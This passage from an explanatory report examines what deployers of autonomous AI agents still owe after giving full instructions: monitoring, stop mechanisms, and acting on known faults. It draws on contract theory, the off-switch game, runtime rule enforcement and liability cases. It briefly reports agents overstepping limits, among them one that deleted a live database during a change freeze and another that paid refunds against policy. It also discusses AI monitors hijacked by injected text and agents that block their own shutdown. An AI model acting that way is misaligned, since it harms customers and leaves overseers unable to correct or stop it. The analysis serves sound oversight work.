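# What Deployers Must Still Watch and Stop After Giving an Autonomous Agent Full Instructions

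## The parties, the instructions and the duties in question

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal through many steps and acts on other systems without a person approving each step. Most agents now in use are built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a system that breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls outside software such as databases and web browsers, carries out the intermediate steps by itself, changes something outside itself (for example, by sending an email or making a payment), and adjusts its plan to the results. Firms use agents to screen job applications, write code, process invoices and deal with customers.

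Before handing work to an agent, a person normally writes down what the agent should do and must never do. The dispute is about what duties that person still has once the agent is running.

### The refund agent

Customer service is among the most common uses that Nannini and colleagues list. An agent doing this work reads a query, looks up the order history, issues a refund or changes an order, and passes some cases to staff. Suppose a British online clothing shop runs one. In a few pages of plain English, the shop instructs the agent to refund unworn goods returned within 30 days of delivery, to pay no more than £200 without staff approval, and never to change a customer's bank details. The agent must pass anything it cannot classify to a person. It has an email account, read access to the order database, and a connection to the payment service that refunds customers' cards.

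Instructions and tools limit an agent in different ways. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and their permissions. Autonomy is the agent's freedom to choose how to reach the goal, which depends on how detailed the instructions are and how often a person steps in. If the shop writes the £200 limit only into the instructions, the agent still has a tool that can send £2,000. If the shop also sets the payment service to reject larger sums, those payments fail even if the agent attempts them. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries advise firms to use both explicit "do-not-do"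 rules and hard constraints such as lists of blocked actions.

The specification is the written instructions, limits and prohibitions that the agent receives before it starts. A full specification is one that its author believes covers every case that matters, though even a careful and sincere author can be wrong about this.

The refund agent involves four parties. The developer builds the model or the system. Here that is an AI company, perhaps with a software firm that turned the model into a customer-service product. The deployer is the shop, which runs the agent. The overseer is the person the shop assigns to watch the agent and stop it if needed, such as the customer-service manager. The customer is affected by what the agent does but had no part in writing its instructions.

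Other writers use these names differently, which causes confusion. The EU AI Act calls the developer a "provider". *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) uses "user" for the party that the Act calls a deployer, and keeps "deployer" for an intermediate firm that adapts an AI system to a more specific use. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in the 2023 OpenAI white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, also distinguish developer, deployer and user. In their terms, the shop would probably be a user if it bought a finished product and a deployer if it built its own agent on somebody else's model. Security agencies tend to write "operator". One company can also fill two roles at once, and Nannini and colleagues point out that it then has two separate sets of obligations under the EU Act.

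### Two ways for a refund to go wrong

A customer returns a £350 coat, and the agent refunds the full price at once without anyone's approval. This is a deviation, meaning behaviour that departs from the specification. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, reported a real example from Suja Viswesan, a vice president at IBM, in which a customer-service agent approved refunds that broke its company's refund policy. The account is second-hand and does not name the company, so it illustrates the failure but does not show how common it is.

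Suppose that in early December the shop promised customers they could return Christmas presents until the end of January, but nobody added the promise to the agent's instructions. On 20 January a customer asks to return a jumper that arrived on 5 December. The agent follows its instructions and refuses because the 30-day limit has passed, which breaks the shop's promise. This is a specification fault, meaning harm that the agent causes while following the specification, because the specification permits it or omits the case. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a more technical example, in which an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible disables security updates to avoid restarts. This is also a specification fault, unless an instruction prohibited disabling the updates.

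The two failures can look the same to a customer. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, gives the example of a refund agent that does "not always" take the firm's extended returns policy into account. This is a deviation if the firm included the policy in the agent's instructions, and a fault in the specification if it did not. The words "not always" suggest a deviation, since an agent that had never been given the policy would probably miss it nearly every time, but a manager who has seen only one complaint cannot tell. In either case, the regulator advises refining the prompts and workflows quickly. The difference matters for the deployer's duty because better instructions would have fixed the missing policy, while an agent that already departs from its instructions may depart from better ones too.

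A deviation counts as known once anyone on the deployer's side has seen or heard of it, even if that person is the most junior clerk, who opens the complaints.

### Watching, stopping and acting

Much writing on AI uses one word, "oversight" or "monitoring", for everything a deployer does after launch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, describes a single stage of "operation and monitoring" in which people observe, assess and correct an agent's behaviour. That phrase covers duties to watch the agent, to keep a working means of stopping it, and to act on what is known.

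Watching an agent, or monitoring it, means gathering and reading evidence of what it does. A shop that stores every log but reads none of them is not monitoring its agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want operators to follow all of an agent's operations, including its internal steps as well as its inputs and outputs. They also warn that agents' logs grow large and repetitive, that agents can act faster than people can follow, and that a tool may do things that the monitoring doesn't capture. The shop would therefore benefit from comparing the agent's log with the payment service's own record of what left the account.

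A means of stopping here includes any way to pause, stop, correct or reverse what the agent does. Shavit and colleagues distinguish between halting one category of actions, for instance by withdrawing the agent's financial credentials, and shutting the agent down. A shop that can only shut the agent down must cut off every customer to stop one kind of mistake, so it may well hesitate. Shutting the agent down in the middle of a task also leaves the task unfinished. Shavit and colleagues imagine an agent that is arranging a meeting of five people and halts after two invitations. In the shop, the agent may have emailed a customer to promise a refund but not sent the money. Shavit and colleagues suggest that agents prepare a fallback before they begin, such as a message that goes out automatically on shutdown. They add that the user should be able to stop any other agents that the first one has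 started, and that the agent should not be able to block its own shutdown.

A working means of intervention requires both software and a decision right, which is the recognised authority of a named person or team to order an intervention. If the manager needs the director's consent to use the off switch, and the director is on a long flight, the shop has no working means of stopping the agent that afternoon.

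A deployer must act on a problem once it knows of it, however it found out. The Competition and Markets Authority tells firms to act quickly once they realise that an agent is performing badly and that the results may break the law, especially where the agent deals with large numbers of people or with vulnerable customers. The duty covers known faults in the specification as well as known deviations from it.

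A deployer can meet one of these duties and fail another. The manager reads the refund log every evening and spots the £350 coat on the first day, but she can't stop the agent because only the software supplier can switch it off, and the supplier's help desk is closed until Monday. Another shop tests its off switch every month but never reads the log, so the agent overpays for six weeks when the shop could have stopped it. A third shop has the log, the switch and a manager with authority to use it, but she decides to let the agent run until the weekend sale is over. A fourth shop never checks on its agent. When a customer happens to complain, it responds well by suspending refunds within the hour, but it would not have known about the problem without the complaint.

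The EU AI Act lists watching and stopping as separate items. In the passage that *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) quotes, developers must supply "high-risk" systems in a form that lets the people assigned to oversight monitor their operation and halt them with a "stop" button or something similar. An ordinary refund agent would not normally be high-risk, but on Nannini and colleagues' reading, a customer-service agent becomes high-risk when it takes part in decisions on credit or insurance.

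### Blame, tasks and liability

People in this debate use "responsible" in several senses and switch between them. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or credit, and normally depends on what they knew and could have done. An assigned task is work that belongs to a role. A manager whose job includes reading the refund log each morning fails at that task if she doesn't read it, even on a day when every refund was correct. Legal liability determines who must pay or face a penalty, and it can fall on a party that did nothing blameworthy.

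The Competition and Markets Authority tells firms that they are liable for an agent as they are for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. A breach of consumer law can cost a firm up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Firms can try to shift the loss by contract. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) describes how Citi changed its user agreement to make customers responsible for what happens through any outside agent they let into their accounts, though such terms do not automatically override federal consumer protection law. Being liable does not show that the customer was careless. Shavit and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that is told to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake but buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead. The developer, the deployer, the user and the airline could each have prevented the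 purchase, and each can blame the others. In the worst case, the party held responsible could not reasonably have prevented it.

Loose wording can shift responsibility onto the software. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) aims to trace causal responsibility, leaving aside whether outcomes are good or bad. It then gives the agent "ultimate responsibility" for shielding the end user from harm, and the end user "final responsibility" for using the service in the first place. An agent can help cause a loss, but it cannot pay compensation. Shavit and colleagues hold that at least one person, company or other legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes, so that someone has a reason to prevent it.

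### Before, during and after a payment

An agent's work consists of many actions, so a particular action can be checked beforehand even when the agent has been running for hours. In the shop, this means the £350 refund waits in a queue until the manager approves it. IMDA describes a similar arrangement, in which the agent needs approval only at critical steps such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. A check during the work means the manager, or a program that alerts her, follows the refunds as they go out and interrupts. A single card payment finishes almost at once, so in practice she interrupts between payments, for example after the third bad one and before the fourth. A check afterwards means she reads the week's refunds on Friday and corrects what she can.

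The usefulness of reading the log on Friday depends on whether anyone can undo the action. The jumper is an easy case because the shop can write to the customer, apologise and pay her, and she has lost only a little time. The £350 is harder to recover, since it has reached the customer's card and he may have spent it. According to Black Enterprise, the bank Chase has warned its customers that transactions they authorised might not be reversible. Where nobody can bring the money back, only a check before the payment or an interruption during the run can prevent the loss. Reading the log afterwards can't recover the money, but it still protects the next payment and reveals a deviation that had gone unnoticed, which creates a duty to act. Shavit and colleagues conclude that actions that can be reviewed only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval.

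IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale, and reserves human approval for significant checkpoints such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. Shavit and colleagues consider using a second AI system to monitor the first one's reasoning and actions. This monitor is faster and cheaper than human review, but if it runs on the same model as the agent, it may double the computing cost, and malicious text that hijacks the agent may also hijack the monitor.

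A deployer can try to write the checks into the specification. The £200 limit is an example, an instruction to stop and ask. It works as long as the agent follows it, but the agent did not follow it when it came to the £350 coat. The payment service had no separate limit and no one was reading the log, so that instruction was the shop's only safeguard.

### What the shop's owner might claim

To discharge a duty is to fulfil it so that nothing more is owed. Imagine that the owner of the shop has spent a month on the instructions, had a lawyer review them, tested the agent on last year's returns, and now believes the instructions cover every case that matters. He has a full specification, and he claims that he has discharged his duty and that any misbehaviour from now on is the fault of the agent or the company that built it.

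The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask for explicit prohibitions and continuous monitoring, and the Competition and Markets Authority asks firms to train their agents, then monitor and fix them. This guidance does not outright refute the view that full instructions make monitoring unnecessary, because it leaves open why monitoring is required. The reason may be that most instructions are poor, in which case an owner who writes better ones may monitor less, or even stop if the instructions are good enough. Or monitoring may be required however good the instructions are, because they state only what the agent should do, and the owner needs the log to find out what it did.

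His claim also has to be tested separately against three duties: to watch the agent, to keep a working means of stopping it, and to act on what is known. A full specification might discharge all, some or none of them. For example, he might be right that he need not read the log but wrong that he can do without an off switch, or right about both and still have to act when the first complaint arrives.

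## Why complete instructions can still need watching

The shop's owner claims that his instructions cover every case that matters and that the agent will follow them. The Christmas jumper counts against the first claim, and the £350 coat counts against the second. Economists and lawyers have studied the problem of coverage for decades, because people who write contracts to direct other people's work also struggle to cover every case that matters.

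### Contracts with gaps

In economics, a complete contract specifies what each party must do and receive in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that people can rarely write one, and that designers of AI systems fail to specify goals completely for much the same reasons. Their example is a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Although it looks complete, neither side meant the buyer to pay for rotten peas or the farmer to deliver after a hurricane had destroyed the crop.

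Some gaps in the instructions exist because nobody thought of the case, and others because the case is too rare to justify writing a rule. The shop's owner could spend another week on rules for exchanging gifts that someone else bought with a voucher, but if that happens once in three years, a mistake would do less harm than losing the week. Writing more rules doesn't help when nobody can verify the facts. An instruction to refund only unworn goods covers a coat that the customer wore to a wedding, but the shop's agent sees only a message and perhaps a photograph, and can't tell from either that the coat was worn.

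People also leave gaps in contracts on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate later or to let a court fill in the missing term. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to designers who release a system and plan to revise its goals as they learn more. An owner who works this way needs to look at the results, because they are the only basis for revising the goals.

When a contract doesn't cover a case, someone must decide what to do. In the economic theory, that authority should go to the party whose decisions in such cases most affect the joint profit. The refund agent gets it by default because it holds the payment tool when the unforeseen case arises. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, following the economists Aghion and Tirole, distinguish formal authority, the right to impose one's choice, from real authority, the capacity to do so in practice. The owner can still overrule the agent,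 but an owner who never learns what the agent is doing has only formal authority.

Aghion and Tirole's model also contains an argument against watching. An employee who expects her boss to overrule her has less reason to find things out, so the boss can sometimes gain by staying ignorant. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider this speculative when applied to AI and limit it to advanced systems that act strategically, so it gives the owner of a refund agent little reason not to watch it.

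Human contracts work despite their gaps partly because they carry implied terms. If a worker is paid for each box she carries across a room and a vase is in her path, she walks around it. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she can predict how a court or her employer would judge the breakage and how she would feel about it herself. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. This comparison dates from 2018 and concerns systems that pursue a numerical reward. An agent built on a large language model would probably avoid the vase too, because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing, so its owner has less to spell out. But it still won't know private facts, such as the shop's December promise, unless it is told, and it faces no consequences when it guesses wrong.

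### The semantic gap

Engineers call this problem the semantic gap. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the difference between what people intend a system to do and the explicit specification they build it from. The gap arises because the setting is too complex and changeable to describe in full, because the system itself is complex, and because the system takes over decisions that once relied on human interpretation and ethical judgement. Because the setting keeps changing, the gap can reopen after launch, and the specification then needs amending.

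Training a system on examples does not solve this problem. Burton and colleagues describe a vision system that rates an object as 83% likely to be a pedestrian in one video frame and 26% likely in the next, though a person could not tell the frames apart. The designers don't have to write down what a pedestrian looks like, but they must show that the learned behaviour matches what they meant. Narrowing the setting is more reliable, for example by allowing automated driving only on certain stretches of highway and in certain weather, but the system then does less. The shop could similarly restrict its agent to simple returns within 30 days and leave the rest to staff.

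*PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap exactly for agents that use tools. It defines a policy as what permits or denies each possible action in each possible situation. The specified policy is the one the written rules imply, the required policy is the one the organisation needs, and the gap is the set of situation-and-action pairs on which the two disagree. An agent that breaks the specified policy commits what the paper calls an execution failure, which is a deviation. An agent that obeys the specified policy but breaks the required one commits an alignment failure, which is a specification fault.

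They found such gaps in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, by examining tasks that four leading models consistently failed. Two of the rules seemed adequate until they were applied to particular cases. A retail rule let customers exchange an item only for a different version of the same product, so a customer with a broken chair could not exchange it for an unbroken one of the same version. An airline rule offered compensation for a delay only to customers who complained and wanted to change or cancel their flight, which excluded those who complained but kept their booking.

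Choi and colleagues then built a memory where an agent stores and revises its understanding of the rules, and report that it closed up to 82% of the gap to a version with human clarifications. The agent could do this only because a trusted developer or tester ran it before launch, looked at the outcomes, and reported where its behaviour differed from what the organisation wanted.

### What a checker can catch

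A checker is any person or program that compares an agent's behaviour with its specification. For the coat, it raises an alarm because the agent paid £350 without approval, which is over the £200 limit. For the jumper, it finds no violation because the agent refused a request made 46 days after delivery, which is past the 30-day limit. Using a faster checker or more checkers would not change the jumper result, because the December promise is in neither the instructions nor the log.

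*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an analysis of AI systems that write, defend and test software, concludes that no check against a specification can detect a fault in the specification itself. Only the owner of the underlying requirement can say what the system should have done. Ghanem cites a preprint experiment in which coding agents wrote 48 programs from one specification. Many of the programs failed together, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous. A majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, but using varied programs could not make an ambiguous clause clear.

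A checker can also miss deviations, particularly if it is an AI system that resembles the agent. The agent's probability of making a mistake and the checker's probability of missing it both vary by task. The expected share of tasks with an undetected mistake is the product of their averages across tasks, plus their covariance, which is positive when the same tasks are hard for both. In an invented example, the agent errs on 2% of tasks and the checker misses 10% of mistakes in general. If their errors are independent, 0.2% of tasks go wrong unnoticed. If the checker misses half of this particular agent's mistakes, 1% do, which is five times as many. Ghanem proposes measuring the ratio between these two miss rates by testing the checker on the agent's own mistakes and on mistakes planted separately.

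### Instructions that software can enforce

Deployers can write part of an agent's specification as rules, instead of prose, that a separate program checks before each action. In *The Missing Layer*, Kumar and Jha (2026) call for an engineering discipline devoted to such rules. Their sample specification for a travel-booking agent keeps total charges within the user's budget, requires the user to confirm any large payment within 60 seconds, and removes names and passport numbers from search queries. All the agent's tool calls pass through the program, so the spending limit should hold even if a malicious web page causes the agent to ignore it. They also want business experts to be able to write the rules, and every blocked action to be traceable to a specific version of a rule and the named authority behind it. They have partly built a prototype for agents that load data warehouses but have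 no measured results yet, and they accept that specifications will still contain errors.

Someone has to translate written instructions into rules that software can enforce. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to turn airline and retail policies into formal constraints, then blocks tool calls that would violate them. Its developers add by hand any cases the translation leaves out. Translation can also change the meaning of the instructions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. A business that doesn't check its translation may enforce a rule its owner never wrote.

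The evidence on enforcement is mixed. Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature approach, and one study of household agents found that it reduced unsafe actions by 65.37%. In a study of customer-service tasks, however, blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because agents found other unsafe routes. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that small checks on tool calls raised task success by stopping errors that would have corrupted the database beyond repair. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports no significant effect from similar checks. Dantas and colleagues give most of the field's main claims the lowest grade of certainty, so a shop can't use these figures to predict how well its own rules will work.

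Even perfect enforcement would apply only to what the rules contain. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based system, states that "determinism is not the same as correctness". If the airline's compensation rule were compiled into software, it would deny the same customers every time.

### The value of an off switch

If instructions may have gaps that checkers miss, there is some value in having a person who can stop the agent. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple way to calculate that value. In its model, a robot aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately without asking her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it.

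Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4 (the figures are invented). The person knows which value it has and judges correctly.

| Choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the person | +10 | 0 | +6 |

Deferring is worth 6 because the person lets the good action through and stops the bad one. The gain from deferring is its value minus the value of the best alternative, here 6 minus 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always judges correctly, this gain is never negative, and is positive whenever the agent gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes.

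If the agent is certain that the action is worth +10, acting and deferring both yield 10, so the person adds nothing. The owner with a full specification reasons the same way. He is right to see no benefit in an off switch if his figures are correct, but they may be wrong. If the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, an agent that acts on his certainty averages −2, while one that defers averages 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that even an agent with exact knowledge of a person's values can choose badly if it lacks a fact the person has. The refund agent could know exactly how much the shop cares about keeping its promises and still refuse to refund the jumper.

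Human error reduces the gain from deferring. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the outcome would be good or bad, deferring is worth 6 − 14e. At an error rate of 10% that is 4.6, and above about 43% the agent would do better to switch itself off. Error matters more when the agent is usually right. If the probability of the good outcome rises to 0.95, acting at once is worth 8.5 and deferring to a perfect judge is worth 9.5. Deferring to someone who errs 10% of the time is worth 8.45, slightly less than acting at once. If the agent is certain of the outcome, deferring to someone who sometimes errs can only make the result worse on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

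Their own model of error is milder, because the imperfect person makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. She allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the mathematical constant and a larger β means poorer judgement. With β at 10, she allows the +10 action 73% of the time and the −20 action 12% of the time, and deferring to her is worth about 3.4. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) objects that such assumptions are typically unrealistic and extends the result to arbitrary patterns of belief and error. Real overseers also tend to check less carefully when a system is usually right, which is when their mistakes lose the most value relative to the gain.

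The game simplifies several things that matter to a deployer. It covers a single decision, waiting has no downside, and the person is the only source of information about what she wants. It also assumes that she understands the proposed action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops that last assumption and finds that, when the human and the agent see different information, it is not always best for the agent to defer, even if the human is perfectly rational. A manager with excellent judgment who sees only an alert about "order 4471" and a button marked "stop" may not know enough to decide whether to press it.

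### What watching is worth

The game also leaves out the overseer's wages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large American retailer runs a refund agent like the shop's, which handles 10,000 tasks a month and gets 0.2% of them wrong. That is 20 mistakes at $500 each, or $10,000 a month. If monitoring catches 60% of the mistakes in time to prevent the loss, it saves $6,000 a month, so the retailer gains only if monitoring costs less than that.

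Better instructions reduce the value of monitoring. If they lower the error rate to 0.05%, monitoring is worth at most $1,500 a month, and a full-time reviewer would cost far more than she saved. The shop's owner would then be right not to hire one, but he needs to measure the error rate rather than rely on his belief in the instructions. If he checks 1,000 tasks chosen at random and finds no mistakes, a true rate of up to about 0.3% is still plausible. His test on last year's returns is weaker evidence, because last year's customers had no December promise to rely on.

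The $6,000 also measures only the retailer's own interest. If the agent wrongly refuses a customer, she may lose $80 and never complain, and her loss does not appear in the retailer's accounts. If the deployer also has a duty to its customers, monitoring can be worth more than $6,000.

Now suppose a software update introduces a fault, and the agent starts to get one task in 20 wrong. Ten thousand tasks a month is about 14 an hour around the clock, so the agent makes about 0.7 mistakes an hour and loses about $350 an hour, up from $14 before the update. If the fault begins at six on Friday evening and nobody acts until nine on Monday morning, the delay costs about $22,000.

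Until someone notices a fault, the retailer has to decide whether to pay for monitoring, and the benefit depends on mistakes that may never happen. Once a clerk reports the fault, the retailer no longer has to pay to find it and only has to decide whether to stop the agent. Suppose staff can process refunds by hand at an extra cost of $8 each, or $112 an hour. In a normal hour, stopping the agent would cost $112 to save $14, so the manager should leave it running. With the fault present, stopping costs $112 to save $350. Stopping saves money whenever the error rate is above 1.6%. Even if the retailer had good reason not to pay for monitoring, it should now stop the agent rather than let it run until Monday.

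One bad refund does not prove that the agent has a fault of this kind. Suppose there is a 2% chance of such a fault on any given day, and the manager picks one refund at random and finds it wrong. A wrong refund is 25 times as likely with the fault as without it, so the probability of a fault rises to about 34%. The expected loss is then around $128 an hour, a little more than the cost of stopping. She can also read 50 more refunds. If the fault is present, she has only about an 8% chance of finding no more mistakes. Her first duty after a warning may therefore be to spend an hour checking more closely, even if nobody was watching the day before.

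The same reasoning applies when the manager knows the specification is faulty. Once she learns of the December promise, she can predict that the agent will wrongly refuse the next customer who relies on it, and each further refusal results from her choice to leave the rule unchanged.

### When there is little left to watch

Some agents need very little watching. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, AI systems worked without human help and found 54 of 63 planted software flaws. Ghanem uses the result to argue against a general requirement for human oversight. In Ghanem's scheme, an agent may run unwatched when an automatic process can quickly undo its actions, the possible harm is small, there is an independent check of the result, and outsiders cannot manipulate what the agent reads. Removing duplicate security alerts meets those conditions,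 as does feeding random inputs to a program inside an isolated test system.

Enforced permissions can also leave little to watch. Suppose the shop's agent can issue only store credit, which the shop can cancel, and the payment service caps the total at £100 a day. The shop can then lose at most about £3,000 a month through wrong payments, and will probably lose far less. Occasionally checking a sample of the credits would be enough. Being able to undo an agent's actions helps even when instructions fail. An agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes, but the data was restored from a snapshot.

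Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification, can go further for a narrow property. Ghanem's example is seL4, an operating-system kernel proved to match its specification, given certain assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and the start-up code. The rule "No payment above £200 without a recorded approval" is simple enough to capture the owner's intention almost completely. If a verified payment service enforces it, nobody needs to watch for large unapproved payments, but compliance with "Treat returning customers fairly" cannot be proved this way.

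Requiring approval for every action can also weaken oversight, because a manager who must approve hundreds of small refunds a day may start approving them without reading. Ghanem predicts, as a hypothesis still to be tested, that at high volume, checking a sample of actions within firm limits would catch more errors than approving each one. If this holds, an owner would improve oversight by replacing constant approval with hard limits and a weekly sample.

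The ordinary refund agent does not meet these conditions. Customers write the messages it reads, and a card payment is hard to recover. A cap on payments also does not prevent wrongful refusals, since the agent that refused the jumper refund spent no money. An agent that only tells customers where their parcel is comes much closer to meeting the conditions. Its owner could reasonably leave its log unread for weeks, provided complaints reach someone who can switch it off, but he would have to reconsider if he gave it a payment tool.

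## Four answers to whether instructions end the deployer's duty

Checking a sample of refunds may save the shop's owner more than it costs, but that doesn't settle whether the owner owes it to anyone. Courts have long heard people who delegated work argue that they chose well and gave good instructions. The resulting rules for contractors, employees and company directors don't apply directly to software, but much of the argument about agents draws on them. The four answers are that careful choice and instruction are enough, that the deployer must keep watching, that it must act once it knows of a problem, and that the duty belongs to whoever can see and stop the agent.

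### Blaming the agent

The owner might first try to put the duty on the agent. Air Canada tried something like this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days, although the airline's policy ruled out applications after travel. According to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026), the airline denied liability for what its agents or representatives told customers, and suggested that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this defence and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate.

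The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it leaves open what reasonable care requires. An airline could take reasonable care to mean testing the chatbot properly before launch, and a customer could take it to mean continuing to check the transcripts.

California has barred the same defence by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else shares the fault. If a customer sued the American retailer in California, the retailer could argue that the developer shares the fault, but not that the agent caused the harm autonomously.

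Some philosophers doubt that anyone is to blame in such cases. In 2004 Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". The makers and operators of a machine that learns can't fully predict what it will do, so they lack the control that blame normally requires, and the machine can't properly be blamed either. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023) find the same difficulty in safety-critical systems such as driverless cars, whose developers can't guarantee how an opaque component will behave or define exactly the conditions it will meet. They discuss the philosopher Munch, who thinks such a gap could be welcome because it spares individuals from unfair blame. Ryan and colleagues argue instead that when nobody has worked out who is responsible for what, people are more likely to be blamed unfairly, and everyone learns less from accidents.

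A deployer can also have a duty without being to blame for the outcome. Porter, Ryan and colleagues hold in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) that an AI system can have tasks but not legal or moral duties. The shop's owner may deserve no blame for a refund he couldn't have predicted and still have had a duty to check the log.

### Careful choice and instruction are enough

A homeowner who hires an electrician doesn't have to supervise her. Under the common law, a client is generally not liable for harm done by an independent contractor. The client chooses the result, and the contractor decides how to produce it, insures the work and bears the loss if it goes wrong. The shop's owner could say that he did what a good client does by choosing a reputable product, testing it on last year's returns and giving it careful instructions.

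In *Alonzo v. Menholt* (2024), the Minnesota Supreme Court considered how much care a client must take. Menholt Farms ran its sugar-beet harvest around the clock and hired Braaten Farms to haul the crop. Near the end of an all-night shift, a Braaten driver crossed the centre line and seriously injured Pedro Alonzo, who was driving another truck. The driver had a suspended licence and several convictions for driving while impaired. Braaten hadn't checked his record, and Menholt had never asked how Braaten chose its drivers.

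*Alonzo v. Menholt* explains that a client can be liable for its own carelessness in choosing a contractor, a rule most American states already accepted. Menholt, the client, still won because the judges split evenly on whether a jury should hear the case, so the lower court's judgment stood. The court of appeals had reasoned that, when the work needs no special skill, a client must ask about a contractor's competence only if it has some reason to doubt it. One of its judges disagreed. She thought a jury could find that driving a large truck on public roads is dangerous unless done carefully, and Menholt had hired the contractor, Braaten, because the two owners knew each other.

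The court of appeals' reasoning favors the shop's owner. If the agent has worked for months without trouble, he has no reason to doubt it or investigate. But the contractor rule has many exceptions. The Minnesota court repeated an old remark that the rule is now mainly important "as a preamble to the catalog of its exceptions", and two of those exceptions closely fit software.

One exception, retained control, requires a client who keeps control over part of the work to use it with reasonable care. If Menholt had set the drivers' shifts and routes itself, it would have had to set them carefully. The shop keeps far more control than that, because it writes the agent's instructions, can change them overnight and decides which tools the agent may use.

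The other concerns duties that a client can't delegate, even though someone else may do the work. The old remark came from a 1937 case in which a firm gave part of a contracted job to a subcontractor, who carelessly damaged the customer's building. The firm was liable because it had an absolute duty to perform its contract. The Christmas jumper case is similar because the shop promised its customer a longer return period, and her contract is with the shop, whoever designed the agent that turned her down.

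Unlike a contractor, an agent also has no money and can't be sued. An electrician probably has insurance and will probably stop if she smells burning. If the shop could use the contractor rule to escape liability for an agent, the customer might have nobody left to claim from.

A defender of the rule can reply that the company that made the agent takes the contractor's place. European law partly supports this. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the EU's new product liability directive treats software and AI as products and makes liability for defects strict, so an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. If a company withholds evidence, a court may presume that its product was defective. US law hasn't settled whether such software is a product or a service. The European directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely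 financial loss, so it wouldn't help the customer whose refund the agent refused.

There is also a moral argument for stopping at instructions. Suppose the shop assigns its manager to watch the agent, and she receives 400 alerts a day. Number 312 is about the £350 coat. When the loss is discovered, everyone asks why she missed it. Ryan and colleagues describe an overseer in her position as a "liability sink", who takes the blame for outputs she didn't create and may not understand. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car built to collapse in a crash. If nobody could realistically have done the manager's job, giving it to her didn't protect customers and only provided someone to blame.

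Porter and colleagues offer a test for whether such an assignment is appropriate. The task should be clear, suited to the context and achievable with the person's abilities and support, and it shouldn't conflict with her other duties. It is unrealistic, in their example, to expect a person to take over a driverless car instantly. Reading 400 alerts a day while running a customer-service team would probably fail this test too.

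This is a good reason not to blame the manager, but it doesn't excuse the shop. Porter and colleagues hold that institutions can have legal and moral duties of their own, and the shop chose the number of alerts and gave her no help. It could have hired a second person, raised the threshold for alerts or made the payment service block large refunds. The owner can reply that these measures are part of setting the agent up well, which he claims to have done. That is fair for an agent that can do so little that hardly anything remains to watch, such as the one that only tells customers where their parcel is. But a good set-up for the refund agent would have to include somebody who can watch it.

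### The duty to watch continues

Agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, is a closer comparison than contractor law. The principal gives the instructions, and the agent carries them out. The standard American summary is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), published by the American Law Institute. It isn't a statute, but courts often follow it.

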